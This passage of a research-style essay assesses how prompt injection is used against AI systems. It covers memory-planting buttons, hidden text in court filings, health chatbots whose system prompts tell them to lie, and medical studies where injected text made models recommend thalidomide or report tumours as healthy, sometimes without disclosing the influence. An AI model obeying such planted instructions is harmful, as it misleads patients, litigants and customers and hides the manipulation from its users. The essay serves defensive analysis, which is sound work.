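Both models are old, and no real person received the messages. More importantly, no outsider injected any text. Whoever runs such an agent chooses its role, memory and training, so stopping prompt injection would not prevent this kind of harassment. The result for Gemini's memory suggests what an outsider might achieve by getting abusive text into someone else's agent, but the researchers did not test that. *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of 110 malicious tasks for agents, also includes harassment, but the user makes the harmful request there too.

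Evidence that outsiders use prompt injection to harass people is limited. The remoteli.io episode is a real case, but it was closer to vandalism than to a campaign against a victim. The laboratory results show how readily some models will write abuse, but not that outsiders are using prompt injection to harass people.

### Three routes to a false answer

An outsider gains more from injection when the aim is to deceive, because people may distrust a stranger's website but believe their own assistant's summary of it. In one 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, planted instructions led a search assistant to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

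Einstein's Nobel Prize is so well known that the model had almost certainly learned about it in training. The model therefore probably didn't answer wrongly out of ignorance, which makes this a clear example of injected text changing an answer that would otherwise have been right. However, this was a demonstration, and the paper's observations are qualitative, so they don't show how often a planted instruction of this kind would work.

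An assistant can also give a false answer without any injected instruction. It may repeat a false statement from a web page it treats as reliable, or the model may make a mistake on its own. One way to find the cause is to change the input and ask again. If deleting only the hidden instruction corrects the answer, the instruction caused the error. If the answer is still wrong, the page's ordinary content may have misled the assistant. If it is also wrong without the page, the fault lies in the model. Each version needs several attempts because answers vary.

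False content can enter a model through its training data, before anyone prompts it. The paper *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes studies in which models reproduced familiar false stories about vaccines and alternative cancer treatments from their training data. The models often added causal explanations and scientific-sounding language, which can make a falsehood more convincing and easier to remember. The paper also cites work by Alber and colleagues on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a medical model. The attacker then doesn't need to inject an instruction when a patient asks the model a question.

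Blame also depends on how the AI was misused. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance from CIJMG, an advisory centre of the courts in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, treats filing precedents that a model invented as negligence, because the lawyer should have checked them, and hiding a command in a document as deliberate fraud. It advises judges to work out which has happened before they choose a penalty.

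### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now save facts and preferences, such as a request to write formally, for use in later conversations. Microsoft's *That helpful "Summarize with AI" button?* (February 2026) described companies that were trying to add their own entries to the assistants' memory.

A company adds a button to its web page that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request for the summary and another to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. If the assistant complies, it saves the second request as though it were the user's preference. Weeks later, when the user asks for a recommendation on a related subject, the saved entry may affect the answer. By then the user may have forgotten the button and has no obvious reason to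 connect it to the recommendation.

This attack falls between direct and indirect injection, as when a user copies a passage from an attacker's website. A stranger wrote the instruction, but it arrives as the user's own message. Even a model that always ignores commands in web pages could obey it, because users' messages rank above web pages in authority. To resist the attack, the assistant has to treat a message filled in by a link differently from one the user typed, or ask before it saves anything.

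Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. Besides requesting trust, some prompts tried to save whole passages of advertising copy, and one promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site.

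These counts of attempts are good evidence that people plant such requests, but Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many later answers changed. It illustrated the method with an invented website, whose name then appeared among an assistant's saved memories. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of serious harm are also hypothetical. In one, a parent asks whether an online game is safe and gets an answer based on the publisher's own account.

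It is also debatable whether the result is false information. "This company is a trusted source" is an opinion, and it might be deserved. But the user never expressed that opinion, and later answers may present the company as if it had been chosen through a fair comparison. Microsoft compares the practice to manipulating search rankings and to adware, software that repeatedly shows people unwanted advertisements. The comparison seems right for most of the 50 prompts. If a site that an assistant treats as trusted also carries comments from the public, the assistant might trust those comments too.

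### Hidden messages in court filings

Lawyers and litigants have a motive to influence whoever reads their documents, and courts and law firms increasingly use AI to read them. A person won't see white text on a white background in a document. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that most AI systems extract the characters stored in a file and ignore their colour, so the model receives the hidden text along with the rest.

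Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of a Brazilian state bar association, describes what he calls the country's first public precedent for punishing lawyers for prompt injection. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, found hidden text in a worker's claim against an employer. The text instructed any AI to contest the claim only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received. The court fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,000 (roughly $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*).

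News reports describe this as an attempt to manipulate the court's AI. The wording suggests the target was an AI used by the employer's side, because contesting a claim is the defendant's job. If the employer's lawyer had used an AI assistant to draft the defence, the instruction could have made it weak without the lawyer realising why. Sagin allows for either target. The employer never responded to the claim, so there was no defence to weaken, and the worker partly won by default.

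Accounts also differ on who found the text. *Nota Técnica* (2026), from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, the council that oversees Brazil's courts, says that Galileu, an AI system that the labour courts use, detected the commands and blocked the document. Sagin writes that the judge noticed irregularities while examining the claim, and warns lawyers that the courts' public documentation describes human review more than automatic filters. Both accounts may be true, since the council says that the judge also checked the text.

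Within days, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice announced that it had also found petitions with injected prompts among its own cases. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports that by July, a labour court in Bahia had fined another lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden prompt.

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça argues that having a human judge make the final decision is not enough protection. Courts use AI to summarise and sort cases, and an injected instruction could make the AI omit an argument or change a case's priority. A judge who relied on the summary might never learn of the omitted argument. This reasoning is sound, and it implies that successful attacks are harder to find than failed ones. The known cases are those in which someone noticed the hidden text, so they don't show how often the method works.

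In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against a medical company, hid similar instructions in a motion, asking any AI model that reviewed the filing to agree with it. A member of the court's staff noticed too much white space on the page, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*. Elliott called the text an "audit" of the court's systems. After the judge questioned him about it, he hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip.

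The instructions had no effect, because the Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings and the judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He did use AI-assisted tools to prepare his decision on the sanction but checked their output himself, according to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can't Secretly Rig It*. He barred Elliott from filing electronically. He compared the hidden text to a secret communication with the court, which the other side can't see or answer, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden "Prompt-Injection" Text In Filings*. Like the court in Parauapebas, he held that the attempt was wrong whether or not it worked.

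404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott, contrary to the hidden text, so a crude instruction in capital letters doesn't always succeed. When the journalists then asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them. That explanation deserves some caution because they asked only after the ruling, and this was one informal test.

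Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a less obvious injection that worked on Vincent, an assistant in the legal research service vLex. In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor tested Vincent with a document containing hidden text disguised as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked for the document's quotations, Vincent reproduced the text, and a fake vLex login screen designed to steal passwords appeared over the chat. Anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it.

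Neither the Parauapebas instruction nor Elliott's changed a ruling, but AI errors have put false statements into a ruling. JD Supra's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Proceedings Underscore Need for Strong Protocols* describes two American judges whose staff used AI to help draft opinions. In one case, an intern researched a securities dispute with ChatGPT, and the published opinion cited statements and cases that did not exist. In the other, a clerk used Perplexity, an AI search engine, and a draft went onto the court's system too early. The courts replaced both rulings. Neither case involved injected instructions, so a filter for them would not have helped.

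### Health chatbots that their developers instruct to lie

The largest set of deliberate falsehoods in these tests came from chatbots whose developers had instructed them to give false answers. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, published in the Annals of Internal Medicine, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could turn five ordinary models into sources of health disinformation. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta.

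The researchers accessed the models through the interfaces that developers use to build products. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious False Health Information*, they wrote system prompts that called for incorrect answers in a formal, authoritative and scientific tone, then asked ten health questions. The questions included whether sunscreen causes skin cancer and whether 5G causes infertility, according to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025).

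Four of the five models gave disinformation every time, according to NEJM, while Claude did so 40% of the time. If the models all faced the same number of questions, the overall rate was 88%. The answers included invented references, which made them look more credible. The researchers also examined chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people can share customised versions of ChatGPT. RT's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports a disinformation rate of 97% for the chatbots examined, which can't be generalised to the whole store.

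In this study, the attacker is the developer, and the victim is a user who asks an ordinary question about sunscreen. The attack is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection, because the developer has broken the AI company's rules and got past the model's safety training. The malicious instruction is in the system prompt, where the developer's instructions belong, and no third party's text has displaced it. A loose reading of the definition might still include this case, because the false answers go against the user's wishes.

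The distinction matters because a defence against injection could make misuse by developers worse. A model trained to follow its system prompt and ignore every competing instruction would better resist a hostile web page, but it would also keep giving false answers for a dishonest developer, even if the user asked for accurate ones. Protection against such developers has to come from platform rules they can't override, or from safety training that makes the model refuse. Claude's lower rate suggests that such refusals were possible even with the models of the time, although Claude still failed on four answers in ten.

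The user can't easily detect the problem either, because the system prompt is normally hidden. A customer of the pharmacy chain could in principle find the hostile review that made the assistant insult her, but she would have no similar way to find out that the chain itself had instructed the assistant to mislead her.

In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, a later study by many of the same researchers, the user was the attacker. Modi, Alex and colleagues tried 90 prompts on six public chatbots in late November 2025. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were substantially vulnerable, particularly when the researchers disguised the request, for instance as part of a story.

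The earlier study tested GPT-4o with a malicious system prompt supplied through the developers' interface, while the later one tested requests typed into ChatGPT, which has its own system prompt and may have extra filters. The later result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the weakness found in GPT-4o. Even if a chatbot refuses to write a false health story for a member of the public, the model behind it might still write one for a developer.

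## Can prompt injection make an assistant give dangerous advice?

Unlike a false health story, which can mislead anyone who reads it, bad advice answers one person's question, and that person may act on it within minutes. Risk frameworks use the label "advice" for two problems. In the first, a model gives advice its developer has not authorised, as when a customer gets the pharmacy assistant to recommend more medicine than the leaflet allows. In the second, the assistant is allowed to answer the question, but an attacker has corrupted the answer, as when planted text changes the dose the father is told.

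Unauthorised advice and corrupted advice need different tests. A tester can detect unauthorised advice by checking whether the model gave any, since even a correct answer breaks the rule. To detect corrupted advice, the tester also has to know what the model would have answered without the attack. Benchmark rates for advice categories mostly measure unauthorised advice. The remedies differ too. A company can reduce unauthorised advice by blocking a topic, but a pharmacy that blocked every question about doses couldn't help the father.

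### Simulated patients and hidden instructions

The most direct evidence on corrupted advice comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), a study in JAMA Network Open. The researchers scripted 12 six-turn conversations. In each, the patient describes a complaint, the model assesses it, the patient asks for treatment and the model recommends one. The patient then asks whether it is safe, and the model gives follow-up advice. They ran each script three times with an attack and three times without on each of three small, cheap models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

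The attack came at the third turn, when software added instructions to the patient's message before the model received it. As with the "summarise with AI" buttons, a third party's instructions appeared to be the user's own words.

For the less dangerous recommendations, the injected text used the patient's details to make a product seem suitable, for example red ginseng for diabetes or the opioid oxycodone for a severe cough. For the most dangerous, it cited invented guidelines or invented reviews of medical research. In one case, the injected text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

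At the fourth turn, the models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in four of the controls. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini made it every time, and Claude made it in 30 of 36 conversations. Claude refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Five of the 12 scripts promoted only ginseng. Without them, the attack still succeeded in 57 of 63 conversations, or about 90%.

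Clinicians had sorted the scripts by potential harm. The paper reports success in all 27 conversations with moderate harm, 42 of 45 with high harm and 33 of 36 with extremely high harm. These totals don't match its own list, which has four high-harm scripts (36 conversations) and five extremely high-harm scripts (45). The "high" and "extremely high" labels are probably swapped in the results, because three of the six failures involved thalidomide and the other three involved oxycodone for coughs, which the list rates as high harm. Correcting the labels gives success rates of 91.7% for high harm and 93.3% for extremely high harm.

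The similar rates don't mean that models resist every level of harm equally well, because the researchers used invented evidence only for the most dangerous scripts. They report that the milder method often failed by itself on those scripts.

The bad advice often remained after the patient asked about safety. At the sixth turn, it was still present in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). The rate was 86.1% for Gemini, 83.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 38.9% for Claude. For opioids, the rate was 50%, but 27.8% of the control conversations also contained mildly inappropriate opioid advice at that point, so the attack can't account for all of the bad opioid advice.

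Lee, Jun and colleagues then tried a refined attack on three flagship models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only the thalidomide script. This time the code added its instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude did so in four. In Claude's remaining run, the injected material appeared in the conversation, but the model corrected itself. None of the models recommended the drug without the attack. Five runs are too few to estimate a precise rate, since a model that resisted the attack a third of the time would still have about a 13% chance of failing all five.

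### Tumours that models reported as healthy

An attacker can also put the instruction in a picture. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Nature Communications, 2025). They collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, with three images of each of six types, including CT scans, ultrasound, photographs of skin and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe the images, with and without an added instruction to report the organ as healthy. They put the instruction in the written request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

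| Model | Tumours missed without attack | Tumours missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that none of these models read scans reliably even without the attack. The attack made all of them significantly worse, and it affected every type of image. With GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny lettering that a doctor could easily overlook did about as much harm as large, clear lettering. Faint lettering did much less harm with the two Claude models, perhaps because they couldn't read it.

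Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to behave ethically reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%. None of the defenses the researchers tried, including having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, protected the other three models.

Clusmann and another member of the team later worked with Zhang, Qadir and colleagues on *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026). The study tested four models on 100 short surgical video clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a needle left in the patient. A false label displayed throughout the clip cut the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. In a separate test on bleeding, a label disguised as an equipment reading misled o4-mini-high as often as an obvious one, but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

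These labels stated false findings, such as that the system had detected no bleeding, but contained no instructions for the model. By a strict definition, they are therefore false information rather than prompt injection.

### How much access does the attacker need?

In the JAMA Network Open study, the attacker can rewrite a patient's message on its way to the model. Lee, Jun and colleagues call this route conceptual but realistic, because a compromised browser extension or plug-in could give an attacker this access. They add that other researchers have shown that prompts can be injected through web searches and retrieved documents, which requires no special access. Clusmann and colleagues also mention browser extensions, and point out that hospitals receive many scans from outside practices, so someone could alter an image before it arrives.

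The reply about browser extensions is only partly convincing. Malicious code in a patient's browser could change the answer on the screen without touching the model, and no improvement in the model would prevent that. Attacking the model does give the attacker one advantage, because the model will then justify the recommendation when the patient asks about it. But the study doesn't show what a stranger could achieve with a web page, which is the threat to the pharmacy assistant.

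Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, a benchmark of medical prompt injection, tested something closer to that. They attacked 13 open-weight models, placing the instruction either in the user's question or in a document that the assistant had supposedly retrieved, such as a fake update to a guideline. An AI judge rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Their main measure is the share of attacked cases with a rating of at least 3:

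severe harm rate = (answers rated 3 or 4) / (all attacked cases)

These are the results for four of the larger models, with no added defence:

| Model | Severe harm, instruction in the question | Severe harm, instruction in a document | Moderate or severe harm, instruction in a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
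| Meditron-70B | 94.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |

Severe harm was less common with planted documents in all 13 models, but they still caused at least moderate harm more than half the time, often by changing how an answer framed or cited the evidence. The last two models in the table have extra medical training, which evidently didn't make them safe.

The size of the gap between the two routes is uncertain. The researchers built the two sets of attacks from different collections of medical questions, which may explain part of the gap. The judge gave no usable rating for 27% of answers, and the researchers counted all of those as unsafe, which may inflate the rates. The planted document was always among the texts the model read, whereas a real attacker would also have to get the assistant to find the page.

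### Would newer models resist?

Most of these models are now old, and *This is an Excellent Paper*, a report on AI grading by Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), suggests that their age matters. In about 40,000 trials, instructions hidden in the papers being graded had negligible effects on most frontier models, but GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible. Because GPT-4o mini is also one of the three models behind the 94.4% figure, that figure is a poor guide to the best current models.

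However, the grading study used simple instructions, and Gemini 3 Pro was still vulnerable to wordy ones in longer papers. The role-imitating attack that Edelman and colleagues tested also worked on newer models, though not with medical questions. Lee, Jun and colleagues respond to the objection about the models' age by citing their flagship test, and argue that attacks can improve faster than defences. That test covered one drug and 15 attacked conversations. No one seems to have published a repeat of either the JAMA Network Open study or the oncology study on flagship models released in 2026. The surgical study ran in February 2026, but its newest model dated from June 2025.

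### What a patient can notice

Suppose the leaflet for the fever medicine gives 5 ml for a child of the daughter's age, and the planted text doubles it. When the father asks his question, the assistant tells him to give 10 ml, says the figure comes from the leaflet, and wishes her a quick recovery. The answer is on the right subject and in the right units, and 10 ml is a normal dose for an older child, so the number doesn't look absurd, as 50 ml might.

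He can't see the system prompt or the hidden line on the web page, and he may not know that the assistant opened that page. If he asks whether 10 ml is safe, the assistant may repeat the figure, as the models usually did in the simulated conversations. Asking again in a new chat helps only if the assistant doesn't open the same page. His best check is the printed leaflet in the box, which the attacker can't change, but he may have asked the assistant because he had thrown the leaflet away.

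A missing warning is even harder to notice than a wrong number. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in hospital discharge letters that a model had to summarise. The instructions, disguised as a style guide, made it write a short, reassuring summary with no diagnoses. Two physicians who knew what kinds of attack to look for checked a sample of the answers for manipulation and flagged almost none of these summaries. They saw only the answers, so a doctor who had also read the letter would have had a better chance of noticing the manipulation.

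In a second task, the attack made the model favour nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. In the style guide version, the model cited an "institutional prescribing note" as its reason in 30 of 50 answers. When the attacker forged a system message instead, the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers and never mentioned an instruction. Without an attack, it never recommended the drug. An odd justification may therefore alert a patient to an attack, but a well-made attack can work without producing one.

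None of these studies gave the advice to real patients, so they don't show how many people would have followed it. Lee, Jun and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the conversations without a clinician's oversight, and argue that patients lack the expertise to recognise invented evidence. That is plausible, but a patient normally needs a prescription to get thalidomide or oxycodone, which gives a doctor and a pharmacist the chance to object. Patients can buy ginseng and children's fever medicine off the shelf. Some of the recommendations that the clinicians rated least harmful are therefore among the easiest for a patient to follow alone.

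In January 2026 the security company Mindgard attacked the public chatbot of Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews some prescriptions in Utah. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), the testers extracted parts of the chatbot's system prompt, then supplied false guidance from an invented medical authority. The chatbot tripled the standard dose of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone. This was direct injection, and most of its effects ended with the session. But Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes a clinical note containing the tripled dose that went to a doctor, who would not have seen the conversation as the attacker did.

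Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that a chatbot's text does not authorise a prescription, and that the Utah system is separate and identifies medicines from the patient's records. He also told Axios that all the company's programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin (*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, 2026). Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, could not confirm or refute that the Utah system was different. The test is good evidence that a user could corrupt the chatbot's advice, but not that anyone received a dangerous prescription.

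### Financial and legal advice

Research on finance covers parts of the problem. In *Between the Lines* (2026), an AI model plays a customer and tries over several turns to get a chatbot to give investment advice it isn't authorised to give. *FinVault* (2026) tests financial agents with prompt injection, jailbreaks and tricks tailored to the industry, such as impersonating someone in authority.

*The Price of Agreement* (2026) is the closest test of corrupted answers. The researchers took questions from two finance test sets and inserted information about the user's preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. Most models then answered wrongly and did not acknowledge the influence. In an agent set-up, accuracy fell less, but the models acknowledged the influence less often. However, the questions had reference answers and did not come from customers deciding what to do with their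 savings.

Attackers have a commercial motive to go further. One of the memory prompts that Microsoft found promoted a financial blog as the main source for future questions about cryptocurrency. Free software lets any website add a button that delivers such a prompt. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how a seller who controls only the content about his own product could steer a customer's assistant towards it without changing any facts, so a customer who checked each statement would find nothing false.

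Customers may not notice worse advice. In the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), which involved no attack, 64 people used AI advisers and seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser even though its advice was worse. No published study seems to have measured how often injected text makes a financial assistant give customers harmful recommendations.

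There is even less evidence on legal advice. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) studies companies that use AI to review contracts written by the other side. A company might ask whether a contract guarantees a certain level of service, and the other side could plant a clause that instructs the AI to answer falsely that it does. The researchers, who work for a company that makes contract review software, found few documented cases of such attacks. They measured whether filters detect the planted clauses, not whether clients receive wrong advice. There also seems to be no legal equivalent of the JAMA Network Open study, such as one where a tenant asks an assistant about an eviction notice and planted text makes it give the wrong deadline for a reply.

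## How much real-world misuse depends on prompt injection?

In the medical experiments, the researchers chose the attacks and carried them out themselves. Their success rates therefore don't show how often real attackers use prompt injection, or how much harm would remain if it stopped working. That share could be written as

dependence = (misuse that would not have happened without injection) / (all misuse)

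Both the total number of misuse cases and the number that depended on prompt injection are hard to count. Many attackers never report what they did, and a case that involved injection didn't necessarily depend on it. A man who jailbreaks a chatbot to write threats might otherwise have used a less restrictive model or written them himself.

### OWASP's vote and its incident records

The largest relevant collection of records supports OWASP's 2026 list of risks. OWASP based earlier editions on a vote by hundreds of practitioners on which risks mattered most. For the new edition, OWASP (2026) also tested the vote against real incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Steve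 Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, said this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to influence the decisions.

The vote still counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leaders' reason, which was that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgment of people who do the work. The two sources agreed on some risks and disagreed sharply on others, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes:

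| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | High | High | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | High | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

OWASP can't have got this result by simply averaging ranks. A risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh on incidents would have averaged 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), behind a risk ranked second on both, which would have averaged 2. Sensitive information disclosure did well on both and still finished behind prompt injection. Perhaps OWASP combined scores rather than ranks, and prompt injection had a very wide lead among voters. Or OWASP may have adjusted for prompt injection's low incident count. Invicti implies this by giving OWASP's explanation of that count as the main reason prompt injection kept first place.

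Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes prompt injection's first place to expert opinion, so that position reflects what practitioners fear. A ranking of risks can reasonably include harm that hasn't happened yet.

### Do good defences explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which organisations work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the public databases, making the risk look smaller than it is. By the same account, practitioners worry less about misinformation, yet it appears often in the records.

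The explanation is plausible, since the rarity of thefts from bank vaults doesn't show that the vaults are a waste of money. But a low count could also mean that few attackers try the method, or that it works and nobody notices. If the herbal seller's hidden line persuades a customer that the authorities have withdrawn a painkiller, she buys the herbal remedy without knowing there is anything to report. The Brazilian courts have a similar worry that nobody will notice when an AI's summary leaves out arguments.

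If defences keep the number of incidents low, poorly defended products should have many more successful injections than well-defended ones that are equally attractive to attackers. Investigators could test this by examining small firms that connected a model to their customers' email without any safeguards. If these firms also had few incidents, even after a search of their records for unnoticed attacks, lack of interest among attackers would be the better explanation.

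Companies' logs would also help. A large number of blocked attempts would support OWASP, if someone had separated real attacks from security tests and false alarms. Investigators could estimate how many successful attacks go unnoticed by planting harmless injections in a company's documents, with its permission, and counting how many its staff detected.

A trend over several years would also be informative, particularly if incidents fell only after companies introduced a defence. Citadelo writes that the exploitation of prompt injection in live products is becoming rarer, but the OWASP data can't support this, because a low count in one year doesn't show a decline and Wilson's remark implies that earlier years had too little data for a comparison.

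Some evidence already counts against a simple version of the defense effect. Companies also spend heavily to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet leaks rank high in the incident record. To explain the difference, OWASP would have to show that defenses against injection prevent a larger share of incidents than defenses against leaks do. Wilson's own view makes this harder to show, since he told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

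The two views are compatible if something other than the model provides the protection. For example, an injected instruction could fool an assistant into trying to send a file to an attacker, but cause no harm because the assistant lacks permission to send it. Neither records of harm nor counts of attacks blocked by a filter would include this case. To detect it, a company would have to log cases in which its assistant tried to do something forbidden and other software stopped it.

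The data don't establish Invicti's claim that low incident counts mean the defences are working. If a high count would show that the danger is growing and a low count shows that defences work, no count could ever justify spending less. Invicti sells security products, Citadelo sells security testing, and the OWASP project's sponsors include several security companies, among them F5 and WitnessAI. Wilson is a senior executive at another security company, Exabeam. These interests are a reason to want better evidence that defences are keeping the count low, but they don't explain the low count itself. OWASP published a finding that was awkward for its own top entry, and a group concerned only with promoting that entry could have left it out.

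### What counts as an incident

Where the records come from affects the result as much as what attackers do. A vulnerability database lists flaws in particular products, and researchers often report a flaw before anyone has exploited it, as with the weakness PromptArmor found while testing the legal assistant Vincent. An entry for such a flaw is evidence of danger but not of misuse. A database of harms, by contrast, records harmful events, whether or not anyone knows the technical cause.

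Mixing the two kinds of records makes a risk's rank hard to interpret. If the project had drawn more records from vulnerability databases and fewer from the harm database, misinformation might well have ranked lower, because a chatbot's false answer is usually not a flaw that a software company can list and patch. The ranks also don't measure how many people were hurt, since one incident might be a bug that a researcher found and another a leak that affected thousands of customers.

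The count of prompt injection cases also depends on how each case is labelled. Citadelo gives the example of a tool that only needs to read and summarise email but also has permission to send it. If an attacker's email makes the tool send messages, the cause is prompt injection, but the attack works only because the tool has a permission it doesn't need. The case could reasonably be labelled either prompt injection or excessive agency. If the messages contained private data, sensitive information disclosure would fit too. Some injections may therefore be counted under the two risks ranked just below prompt injection, but finding out how many would require checking the individual records.

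Classifiers also make mistakes, and they are more likely to get the cause wrong when the report describes only the damage. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check on a similar system, which uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. The team compared its classifications with the consensus of human experts on ten incidents and called this a small pilot for a larger study. Ten cases can reveal obvious problems but are too few to estimate an error rate for thousands. They also come from a different project, so the results are only weak evidence of how accurate OWASP's classifiers are.

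The 1,075 records that OWASP could not classify, about 14% of the total, may include more injections. A victim can usually describe a false answer or a leak, but finding a planted instruction requires access to what the model read, which may be impossible if a web page has changed since the attack. Records of injections could therefore be more likely than records of other failures to lack the detail needed for classification. This would matter only if many of the unclassified records were injections, and the totals don't show that.

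Misinformation ranks high partly because the category is so broad. OWASP's entry covers output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading, none of which requires an attacker. It also includes errors that agents act on. In Invicti's hypothetical example, a coding assistant invents a serious security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer loses three hours to it. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. That may be true, but it is the vendor's interpretation. The ranking reflects how often the records describe a type of failure, which doesn't show what those failures cost or whether an attacker was involved.

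Some of the false answers could have come from injection. If the father in the pharmacy example had reported the wrong dose, a database would probably have recorded that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. The record would include the planted text only if someone had traced the answer back to the web page. Still, models readily produce false statements on their own, so ordinary error is the better assumption for a typical case unless there is evidence of interference.

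OWASP's list has no entry for abusive content, so even a perfect count would not give the share of AI-assisted harassment that depends on prompt injection.

### Misuse without an attack on the model

In an older study, *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from misuse instead, analysing about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They distinguished people who exploited what a generative AI system can do from people who attacked the system itself, for example through prompt injection or jailbreaking.

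The great majority of cases were of the first kind. People mostly used features that were easy to obtain and required little technical skill, for example to imitate a real person or fabricate evidence. Someone who clones a politician's voice with a commercial tool doesn't have to override anyone's instructions, because the tool does what its maker built it to do. The Arup fraud was of the same type.

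This is good evidence that much reported misuse in that period did not need prompt injection. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the sample ended before companies had given large numbers of agents access to email and files, when attackers had less to gain from taking one over. The sample also came from public reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a fake video of a politician than about a hidden sentence that changed one customer's answer. The study included images, audio and video, for which imitation is the obvious abuse, so its proportions don't apply directly to language models.

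The OWASP and DeepMind results shouldn't be combined into a single percentage, because OWASP's records include software flaws and accidents, while DeepMind's cover only reported cases of deliberate misuse. Despite their different methods, both show that prompt injection makes up a small part of the public record.

### Attempts and victims

That record does include real injections, such as the memory prompts that Microsoft found and the hidden text in court filings. These cases are better evidence of intent than laboratory tests, because the attackers acted on their own initiative.

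These cases are much weaker evidence of harm, because Microsoft did not measure the effect on users and the hidden text in Parauapebas and Connecticut did not change any ruling.

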